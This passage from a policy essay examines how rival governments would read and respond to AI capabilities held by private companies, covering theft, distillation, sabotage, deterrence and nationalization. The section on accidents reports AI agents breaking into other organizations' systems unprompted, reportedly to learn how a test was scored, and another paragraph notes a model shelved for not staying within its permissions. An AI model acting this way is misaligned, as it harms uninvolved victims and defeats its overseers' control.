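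The analyst would also have seen OpenAI make a deal with the Pentagon on the same day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. A careful Chinese reader of the 2026 dispute might conclude that Washington handled its companies clumsily but still had all the AI it needed.

### What companies show and what they hold back

A rival can learn a great deal about a foreign company's products by using them. Chinese military researchers have done this, training systems on the outputs of American models. If a company publishes a model's weights, a rival can run the model on its own computers and inspect its internals. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) recommends that analysts of the military balance do this routinely, because commercial AI gives early signs of what armies will have later. It also uses a leaked Chinese dataset called Zhousidun to estimate how well a military system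 trained on such data would work.

Publicly traded companies must also publish their revenue, their spending on computing and the main risks to their business, and securities law punishes false statements. These disclosures don't reveal what a company's next model can do. Companies announce benchmark results, but a company that is raising money has a strong incentive to choose the tests on which it does well.

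A company may not release its best models to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but gave access only to selected organizations. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that an early version could finish tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tests were unreliable for longer tasks, so even outsiders allowed to test the model could establish only a lower bound on its ability. A Chinese analyst without access would have had that lower bound and Anthropic's own description.

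OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little a rival government may learn about an unreleased model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. A foreign government would have learned from this that a stronger model existed and that OpenAI had trouble controlling it, but not whether any American agency had a copy. The Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos while excluding the company's other products, which would give a suspicious analyst reason to think that "unreleased" means only that the public can't buy a model.

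Withheld models also distort the usual measure of who is ahead. The estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months compares only models that outsiders can test. If an American company's best private model is six months ahead of its best public one, the real lead could be thirteen months. If Chinese companies hold back their best models for just as long, the lead is still seven months. Each government knows roughly how much its own companies hold back, if it has asked them, but it has to guess how much the other side's companies do, and a cautious planner will guess high.

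The leading country's own officials may not know much more than the rival does. Washington's alarm over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 started with a finding by Amazon's researchers, and American companies give government testers early access to their models voluntarily. The White House might know very little about a new model, but a Chinese intelligence officer would have trouble believing that. Intelligence services tend to assume that a rival's government knows at least as much about its own companies as the services do.

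Spying could correct a rival government's mistaken assumptions. A spy inside an American laboratory could report that the company and the Pentagon were quarrelling, or that no official had seen the newest system, and a frightened government would then have reason to wait. Better security at the companies would stop spies from stealing model weights, but it would also stop them from sending home this reassuring news. Most governments would still prefer to protect the weights, even though rivals would then rely more on their assumptions.

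### Companies that advertise a race

Some of the evidence a rival government sees comes from companies that benefit from frightening their own government. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim that traces how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. According to the article, the largest companies now promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance.

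Such arguments can bring a company government contracts, lighter regulation, and faster approval for power plants and data centres. Even a reader in Beijing who doubts the race is real can see that the companies describe themselves as instruments of national victory, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they are only businesses. Government officials have also taken up the language. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a foreign government would take more seriously than an advertisement.

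The paper gives evidence of what companies told Washington, but not of how much Beijing believed. Chinese analysts can recognize lobbying, since Chinese companies also invoke the American threat when they want subsidies. The lobbying may affect Washington more, and a US government that has come to believe it is in a race will act in ways that confirm Beijing's fears.

Americans miss Chinese signals as well, even public ones. In January 2025, Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming published a full-page article about how AGI might change war in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper. According to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), a post on LessWrong, no Western policy outlet had analysed the article at length more than a year later, and the only translation was partial and had errors. The article gives American officials some evidence of how the PLA would interpret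 a breakthrough at OpenAI.

### Would a rival believe it was an accident?

In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, began breaking into other organizations' systems without being told to. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites. Company-run agents also entered an Australian government portal without authorization that year.

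Suppose the next such portal belongs to the Chinese defence ministry. Its investigators would find a skilled intrusion from computers rented in the United States, which is also what an American intelligence operation might look like. The American government would deny responsibility whether or not it had ordered the operation, and the company would say that its agents had escaped from a test. An ally such as Australia can ask Washington what happened and will probably believe the answer, but Beijing might give the same answer little weight.

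Delay would make this worse. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after its earliest breach. During those delays, neither the company nor its government could have given a foreign victim an honest explanation, and a denial that later proved false would make the next denial less credible.

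Some evidence would be hard to fake. The agents of 2026 attacked an American company and probed American government sites, which makes little sense as an American military campaign. Detailed logs and an outside investigation like METR's would also help. But a rival would need to know about the other victims to see the pattern, and would need time to study the logs. In a crisis over Taiwan, it might lack both the knowledge and the time. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that intruders had already compromised its systems. A government that found an intruder in its command network at such a moment could see it as preparation for an attack and consider a preemptive attack.

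An accident could also mislead a government that was waiting to see whether conversion would happen. In the earlier example, waiting cost 0.12 and attacking now cost 0.15, because the lagging government was certain to detect any conversion and could attack then. Suppose that, if no conversion takes place, the government might still mistake a runaway agent for a converted weapon and attack at the same later cost of 0.20. This raises the cost of waiting by as much as 0.08. If the chance of such a mistake is above about 38%, waiting costs more than attacking now. Perversely, a government that doubts its ability to interpret events then has a reason to attack before they happen.

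A rival government could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Now that AI agents are known to be able to escape, a state that orders an intrusion can blame a company's test. If the victim accepts the excuse, it may miss a real conversion of company AI to state use, but if it never accepts such excuses, it will treat every accident as an attack.

International law helps only a little. In general, a state is responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, so an escaped test agent's actions would not normally count as acts of the American state. But to apply this rule, the victim needs facts about the company and its government that it has to get from the people it suspects.

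### Starlink

The closest precedent is Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX switched on the service there at the Ukrainian government's request, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on it for communications and guiding drones. Russia could see that a private company had changed what Ukraine could win by fighting.

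In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats that used Starlink. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at first said that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to turn it on because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In either version, a company's owner blocked a military operation by a country that his own government was arming.

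Russia's public position did not soften. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", referring to commercial satellites that the United States and its allies were using in the war. Russia judged the satellites by what they did on the battlefield. Musk's refusal had stopped one operation, but the Ukrainian army kept using the network everywhere else. An AI company that barred two uses of its model and allowed the rest would be in much the same position.

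Suspicion of SpaceX also turned out to have some basis. The Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, and by then SpaceX had created Starshield, a separate service for military customers. In 2024 Reuters reported that SpaceX had signed a secret contract in 2021 to build hundreds of spy satellites for an American intelligence agency. A foreign analyst who in 2022 called SpaceX an ordinary business with an independent owner would have been right that its owner acted independently over Crimea, but wrong that the company was an ordinary business.

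China reacted to Starlink without having faced it in a war. In December 2021 it complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. Washington disputed the danger. China held the American government responsible, and in this case the law supported it, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space. In 2022 researchers at a Chinese military institute proposed ways to disable the network if it threatened national security, and the Associated Press later found dozens of Chinese papers on countering it. These papers are studies and don't show that Beijing has decided to act on them.

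Yet Beijing also treated Musk as someone who could make his own decisions. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2022 that China had made clear its disapproval of Starlink's role in Ukraine and had sought assurances that he would not sell the service in China. Tesla's large car factory in Shanghai gave Beijing some influence over him. So a rival can prepare to destroy a company's system as if it belonged to the enemy state while still bargaining with its owner as an independent party. Governments seem most likely to treat foreign AI companies this way, since they lose little by doing both.

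Starlink was easier for a rival to judge than an AI model would be. Anyone can track the satellites, and Russian troops could tell when Ukrainian drones had a connection. SpaceX also kept control of the network, so its refusal took effect at once. If a government has its own copy of a model's weights, the company can't switch that copy off, and foreign observers may not know it exists. A refusal like Musk's could reassure a rival only if the company ran the model on its own computers and the rival could find that out.

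## Would a rival act against a company, and how?

A government that fears a foreign company's AI has many options short of war. It can steal the company's models, copy them through its public service, hire away its staff or cut off its supply of chips. It can also sabotage the company's computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Private ownership makes the milder options much easier, and harder for the company's own government to respond to. It helps less with sabotage and bombing, because a country with several leading companies doesn't lose its lead when one of them stops work.

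### Stealing, copying and hiring

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, because a thief with enough chips can then run the model without the company. A frontier AI developer is probably easier to rob than a weapons laboratory, since it hires quickly, from many countries, and most of its staff have no security clearance. Its government may also never learn of the theft, in which case it can't retaliate. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the company had told its staff but not the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether a hacker works for a foreign government.

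Even when a theft reaches court, the foreign state may face no retaliation. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China. The US government did not retaliate against China.

A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, only because companies sell access to the public. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If so, private companies broke another private company's terms of service, and neither government had to treat the matter as an act of state. But a copier gets only part of the ability of a model already on sale, so it stays behind,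 and it gets nothing from a model the company keeps private.

A rival that hires a company's staff gains people who know how to train the next model, which stolen weights can't provide. An engineer can usually change employers legally, whereas a government would treat a nuclear weapons scientist who moved to a rival state as a defector. Liang Mong-song was a senior engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, then worked at Samsung, and in 2017 became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Two years later, SMIC began mass-producing much more advanced chips. Beijing's travel curbs on its own AI researchers suggest that it takes the loss of such people seriously.

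All three methods suit a government that plans to follow close behind the leader, as Mueller suggests Beijing might. Such a government wants the leading foreign companies to stay in business, because it can't learn much from a company whose data centres it has destroyed. A state that is stealing successfully therefore has a reason not to sabotage or attack the companies it steals from.

Following the leader works only if the lead is short-lived. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary because they will either catch up in AI or gain a strategic advantage elsewhere. A government can tolerate being seven months behind if it expects this, but not if it believes the first AGI will improve itself faster than anyone can copy it. A follower also needs some access to the leader's work. When companies guard their weights better, keep their best models private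 and refuse foreign customers, they protect their lead but also take away the rival's most attractive alternatives to force.

### Cutting off chips

A ban on chip exports affects a whole industry, and the government that imposes it can't deny responsibility. Washington's controls on sales to China are the main example. They work partly because Chinese AI companies, like American ones, buy their chips on a world market, whereas a government arms programme would try harder not to depend on foreign suppliers. But Washington also had to make American companies give up sales, and the chip designer Nvidia lobbied against the controls.

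Such a ban invites trade retaliation rather than force. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that chip and weapons makers need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the controls for a year.

Beijing can't do the same to American AI companies, because it doesn't make their chips. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is in dispute. China could interrupt the supply with a blockade or an invasion, but either would risk war with the United States. China would also have other reasons to take these steps, so American officials would find it hard to tell whether an AI lead had influenced the decision.

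### The sabotage of Sony Pictures

The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures Entertainment is a well-documented case of a state sabotaging a private company. On 24 November employees found that their computers no longer worked. Intruders had copied the studio's files and then wiped nearly half of its personal computers and more than half of its servers. They published private emails and unreleased films, and threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader.

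On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government for the attack. Some security researchers doubted this at first, but in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer and set out detailed evidence. President Obama called the attack "cybervandalism" and said it was not an act of war. In January 2015 his government imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals.

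North Korea destroyed much of the network of Sony Pictures, an American company, and faced only mild consequences, but this may not be because Sony was privately owned. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the sabotage of its state-owned uranium plant that became public in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Governments seem reluctant to answer a cyberattack with force if it kills nobody, whoever owns the target. The attack on Sony, a film company, also did not change the balance of power. If an attack had destroyed the best American AI model during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington would probably have taken it much more seriously.

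Sabotage of a company may be easier to deny than sabotage of a state laboratory, because companies have many enemies, including criminals who attack them for ransom. The FBI took 25 days to name North Korea as responsible for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. A company might also mistake sabotage for an engineering failure, or keep quiet to protect its reputation. But unlike a secret government project, a company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

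### Drones in the Gulf

In 2026 Iran showed that a state at war will attack commercial data centres. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment companies and a delivery app in the region had outages, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work elsewhere. These appear to be the first military attacks on the data centres of a large American cloud company.

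Iran's motive is less certain than the damage. The Iranian news agency Fars reported that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, but offered no evidence of such support. Tasnim, another agency close to the Guards, later listed possible targets in the region belonging to American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

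Iran struck during a war that had already begun, rather than starting one to stop an AI project, so the strikes were not preventive attacks. No public evidence suggests that anyone was training a frontier model at these sites. The strikes do show that cheap drones can put a commercial data centre out of action, and that civilian ownership will not protect one in wartime.

Companies build data centres where they can find electricity, land and investors, so some are in countries within easy range of a hostile neighbour. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in a very large campus planned for Abu Dhabi. An attack there would destroy American property on another country's territory, and Washington might feel less bound to retaliate than it would for an attack on Texas. A government would be unlikely to put its most important weapons programme in such a place.

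### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI before joining Meta to lead its AI work.

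Hendrycks and his co-authors begin with a state that is close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state keeps control of it, other states may be at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states can't accept either outcome, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. Since each state can foresee this, none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the great powers, because sabotaging such a project is relatively easy.

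To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to understand each other's escalation ladder, which rises from spying through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They would also like governments to build large data centres away from cities and to spare ordinary consumer AI services. Among writers who estimate the likelihood of preventive conflict, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme.

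The theory assumes one project per state and a government that can stop it. Competing companies complicate both assumptions. Suppose four American companies are racing, and three of them trail the leader by two, four and six months. If Beijing disabled the leader for a year, the United States would lose only two months, because the second company would take the lead. Disabling the top three would set it back six months, and a one-year setback would require disabling all four. If each covert operation independently had a 70% chance of escaping attribution, the chance that all four did would be about 24%. Sabotage on that scale would look like a campaign against the American technology industry.

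When several competing companies share the AI lead, Washington is more likely to find a willing supplier, so a rival has more to fear. The lead is also harder to destroy. Still, most of the companies depend on TSMC's factories for their chips, and several rent computing power from the same cloud providers, so an attacker might do more harm by targeting those factories or providers than by targeting a single company.

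The threat also works only if the government that receives it can hold back all of its companies, including those that have done nothing to provoke it. In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, but it was restricting who could use them. It has never tried to stop several companies from training new ones. If it stopped only the leader, the others would catch up and Beijing would have to repeat its threat.

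Companies may fear sabotage more than governments do, because they bear the cost directly and may not be insured. In 2017 the drug maker Merck lost about $1.4 billion to NotPetya, a cyberattack that Russia's military had aimed at Ukraine. Merck's insurers refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war, and settled only after years in court. A board that expected its company to be Beijing's next target might slow its AI work without an order from Washington. It might equally hide its progress, because under MAIM the company that is visibly first is in the most danger. Rivals would then have less evidence about who was ahead, and MAIM depends on their having plenty of it.

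Evidence of this kind is already scarce. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), AGI development is extraordinarily difficult to monitor or respond to because it takes place inside commercial clouds, whereas governments can verify and attribute nuclear weapons activity. The outages in the Gulf suggest that a cloud provider may run a training project in the same complex that serves hospitals and banks. An attacker could hardly follow the advice to spare consumer services there, and companies from its own country might be among the customers.

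Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty, because a government might restrain its companies to avoid even a small chance of losing its largest data centres and being drawn into a war. That seems plausible for a single, openly declared attempt to build superintelligence, but less so when five companies each release a slightly better model every few months, since a rival would have to choose which release justified an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead, because threats to enforce limits on AI would themselves be threats of preventive war.

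### Why the likelier war is to keep a monopoly

In their working paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, ask when a state would carry out such a threat. Clark (2025) quotes their four variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Each looks different when companies hold the capability.

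| Variable | What private ownership changes |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | Smaller or slower if the government has trouble using what its companies build |
| How well different preventive strategies would work | Theft and copying work better; sabotage of one company achieves less |
| What those strategies would cost | Mild measures bring little retaliation; bombing remains an attack on another country |
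| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Trade with foreign companies may reduce hostility, but companies that advertise a race may increase it |

They argue that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that officials who have learned to take powerful AI seriously are also more likely to attack.

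Burdette and Demelash apply the four variables to three scenarios of how preventive pressure could lead to war. They find that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is unlikely, but more likely than a war to prevent one. This makes sense, because a state with a monopoly already knows what AGI can do and may expect to win a war by using it, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast and would be attacking a stronger enemy. But the finding is a reasoned judgement about a situation that has never occurred, and the nearest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, ended without a preventive war.

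A private company would probably want to be the only seller of a capability that everybody can buy, while a government trying to preserve a military monopoly has to keep the capability away from rivals. Selling the capability also weakens the monopoly, since customers can copy the model by distillation and foreign armies can learn what it does. A company that made most of its income abroad would have good reason to oppose a government that wanted to stop foreign sales, and even more reason to oppose one that wanted to bomb foreign competitors.

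Companies don't all see their interests this way. Anthropic accepted a loss of revenue when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It has also publicly supported export controls on chips, which also slow its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes its money by selling to everyone, has opposed the controls. So a leading AI company might well lobby for measures that preserve an American monopoly if it could still sell to the rest of the world.

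War would be much less attractive to the company. Its data centres would be among the first targets, and fighting around Taiwan would cut off its supply of chips. It would also gain less from a foreign competitor's destruction than its government would, because it would still have American competitors. But companies don't decide whether their country goes to war, so their interest in peace would matter only if they could influence officials or refuse to supply the models the government needed to fight.

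Competition at home also undermines the monopoly. If a second American company reached AGI three months after the first, each would have reason to lower its prices and find new customers, and staff would move between them. Washington would then have to control what several companies sold and published before it could deny foreign governments access. The war that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely therefore requires a government with firm control over its companies.

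### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

In all of these cases, an attacker has to consider whether it would be starting a nuclear war. Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. To escape deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. He expects AGI to provide neither, because both tasks are extremely complex and nobody could test a plan for either under real conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, systems with no network connection and other ways of delivering its weapons. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

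If Fearon is right, a lagging nuclear power has less to fear from losing the AI race. It also has a strong reason not to attack the leading companies, since they are in a country that has nuclear weapons too. Both arguments hold whether companies or governments own the data centres. The lagging power could still turn to theft or sabotage, which nuclear powers have used against each other for decades. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons or turn societies against themselves.

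Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the great powers would fight a preventive war over AI, partly because politicians with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Private ownership strengthens this argument, because a company training a model for office work looks more harmless than an army training one for hacking, even if the two models could do the same things. Rendall's team doesn't find this wholly comforting, since the complacency that makes war less likely may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

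But leaders may not believe Fearon, and Mueller thinks stability depends on what they believe. Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest add that a government that feared for its survival might accept the risk of nuclear escalation. A company can add to these fears with a careless claim about what its next model will do to a country's defences.

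### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller describes three strategies, which deterrence theorists would recognize, for preventing attacks on AGI projects: protecting and preempting, threatening and responding, and reassuring and rewarding.

A country can protect its projects by hardening them, concealing them or making them able to recover quickly, so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's recommendation of "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if the route to AGI depends on ever larger computing clusters. Companies tend to concentrate their computing in a few enormous sites, which are cheaper to run and better for training. Amazon builds each cloud region as several separate sites so that customers can survive the failure of one, but the drones damaged two sites in the Emirates on the same day. A company has little reason to pay for protection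 against a foreign air force, so its government would probably have to pay or make protection a condition of building. Concealment is harder still for a company that needs investors, planning permission and a connection to the power grid.

Threatening retaliation works best when everyone can see who attacked. Mueller accepts that a large strike with missiles or aircraft would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain secret. Threats to retaliate for a limited attack are also hard to make credible. A government that wanted to deter attacks on companies would have to announce that it would treat them as attacks on the country, and decide whether that included the theft of a model or a ruined training run. After the Sony case, a foreign government has some reason to expect little more than sanctions.

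Reassurance and rewards make peace more attractive than attack. Mueller's examples include transparency and agreements to share technology. A company that sells to foreign customers already provides a little of both, and a government that depends on the service has something to lose by bombing the supplier. But no rival could safely treat a commercial subscription as a guarantee, because the supplier or its government can withdraw the service. Chinese firms already have no access to Claude, and for 18 days in June 2026 no foreigner could use Anthropic's best models.

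Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build on the first of the three strategies. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because it rests on the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want Washington to prepare to ride out the transition, whoever is ahead, by making the whole AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. It draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines are one example, since an attacker who could not destroy them had nothing to gain by striking first.

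Rideout conflicts with MAIM on whether data centres should be vulnerable. Hendrycks and his colleagues rely on each side being able to disable the other's projects, so a country that hardened its data centres would escape the threat meant to restrain it. Frelinger and Mueller want attacks on AI projects to fail. For an industry of competing companies, Rideout looks more practical because it doesn't require a rival to identify the dangerous project or a government to stop its companies on demand. The four companies in the earlier example already provide some of the redundancy it calls for.

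Rideout doesn't remove the rival's fear of how a protected lead might be used, though. A lagging government that sees data centres going underground may conclude it must act before the work is finished, just as Russia's army programme alarmed Germany before 1914. It would have still more reason to worry if soldiers guarded the sites and officials worked inside, because it could no longer be sure it was dealing with a company rather than a government.

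## Does nationalization calm rivals or provoke them?

Nationalization means that a government takes ownership or direct command of a company or its key assets. It removes a rival's doubt about whether the company acts for its government, and that doubt is one reason for a frightened rival to wait rather than attack. But nationalization could also make an attack harder and give the rival a single government to negotiate with.

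Most governments would nationalize AI companies gradually, if at all. In soft nationalization, the state increases its control through contracts, security rules, licences or share stakes, without taking full ownership. These small steps would probably alarm rivals very little. The most dangerous course seems to be suddenly merging several companies into one project and announcing it long before anyone can protect it.

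### Why governments want more control

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected officials to neglect the technology until something frightened them, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself or proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies. They would then act within weeks, as governments did when Covid spread in March 2020. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalization, because the government might deal with the merged lab much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing.

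Aschenbrenner thought the danger of theft was almost enough by itself to justify the project. He doubted a private company could keep its weights from China's intelligence services, because this would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection that only a government can provide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that reached a similar conclusion about thieves who work for a state.

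Safety was another of his reasons. He imagined a laboratory deciding whether to delay a training run by three months over some worrying test results, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen its weights. He did not trust competing companies to slow down together, though he was not confident that a government would decide well either.

He was also uneasy about private power, and compared letting a chief executive control superintelligence to letting one command the nuclear arsenal. Katzke and Futerman (2024) have the same worry about a state project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, and could use it to stage a coup.

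Fear of China prompted the most prominent official proposal, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in November 2024. Congress has not created one. Some of the shocks that Aschenbrenner expected have since occurred, including models breaking into other organizations' systems without being instructed to. But Washington has so far responded with an export order, a ban on one supplier, and a voluntary agreement with the leading companies on internal controls and outside audits.

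### The argument over stakes

In 2026 the American debate was more about public ownership stakes in AI companies than about a new Manhattan Project. Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary, in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested government stakes to the Trump administration in early 2025. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the top AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. President Trump said the same week that the American public could become a partner in the companies.

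On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026), a Reuters story, says OpenAI suggested that its competitors do the same. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Reuters could not verify the FT's report. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* says the talks were still "conceptual" and the plan might need an act of Congress. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) estimates that the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. In that article, Mike Masnick says he thinks Trump is demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

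On 28 September, *TIME* reporters asked Trump whether he would nationalize the leading AI laboratories, and he said no (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He claimed that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

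Others want the state to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalization, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public can't leave to a few rich men. He attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, under which he says regulators would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He also points out that some researchers keep building a technology they think could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, had warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize".

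In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against every form of nationalization. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and share stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and thinks both would lead officials to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He argues that markets find out what works by letting many firms try different things, and that a government that owned part of some firms would no longer treat them all impartially. He would address AI's dangers through broad taxes and general regulation.

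If Thierer is right that nationalization would slow the leader down, a rival might welcome it. A planner in Beijing would have less reason to attack an American project after watching it stagnate. But the planner would have to decide how to respond to the takeover years before anyone could tell whether it had slowed American progress.

### From contracts to a state project

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote in 2024 that the US government was more likely to gain control of the companies through many separate measures than through a single nationalization. A rival's decision whether to attack depends on the chance that the government will convert a company's AI for use against other states, how much of that conversion the rival can see, and what the rival would lose by attacking. Each measure affects these factors differently.

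| Step | Chance of conversion | What a rival sees | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A little higher, though the company keeps the weights and can refuse some uses | The announcement, but seldom the use | About the same |
| Security rules | Higher for the first step, learning what the company has | Public orders, but little of what testers learn | Higher, especially for theft and sabotage |
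| Shares without votes | About the same | The whole transaction | Slightly higher, because the state loses money too |
| Shares with a veto or board seat | Higher in a crisis | The legal right, but not how officials use it | Slightly higher |
| Single state project | Much higher | That the project exists, but not what it does | Lower while the site is exposed, then much higher |

Security rules are the hardest to judge. A rule that makes a company vet its staff and secure its weights gives the government no new access, so it adds little to the chance of conversion. But it stops a rival from keeping up by stealing. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for any American project to build superintelligence. If China can steal from the project, it will keep pace and the project will achieve little, but if it can't, it may intervene by force. A weaker form of this dilemma applies to a private company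 that follows strict government security rules.

Small stakes should worry a rival least. The US government's stake of about 9.9% in Intel came without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A 5% stake in OpenAI on the same terms would give officials no access to a model and no say in its uses. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). That would give Washington a financial reason to help the companies grow and to support their commercial sales, including foreign ones, which give a company reason to stay independent.

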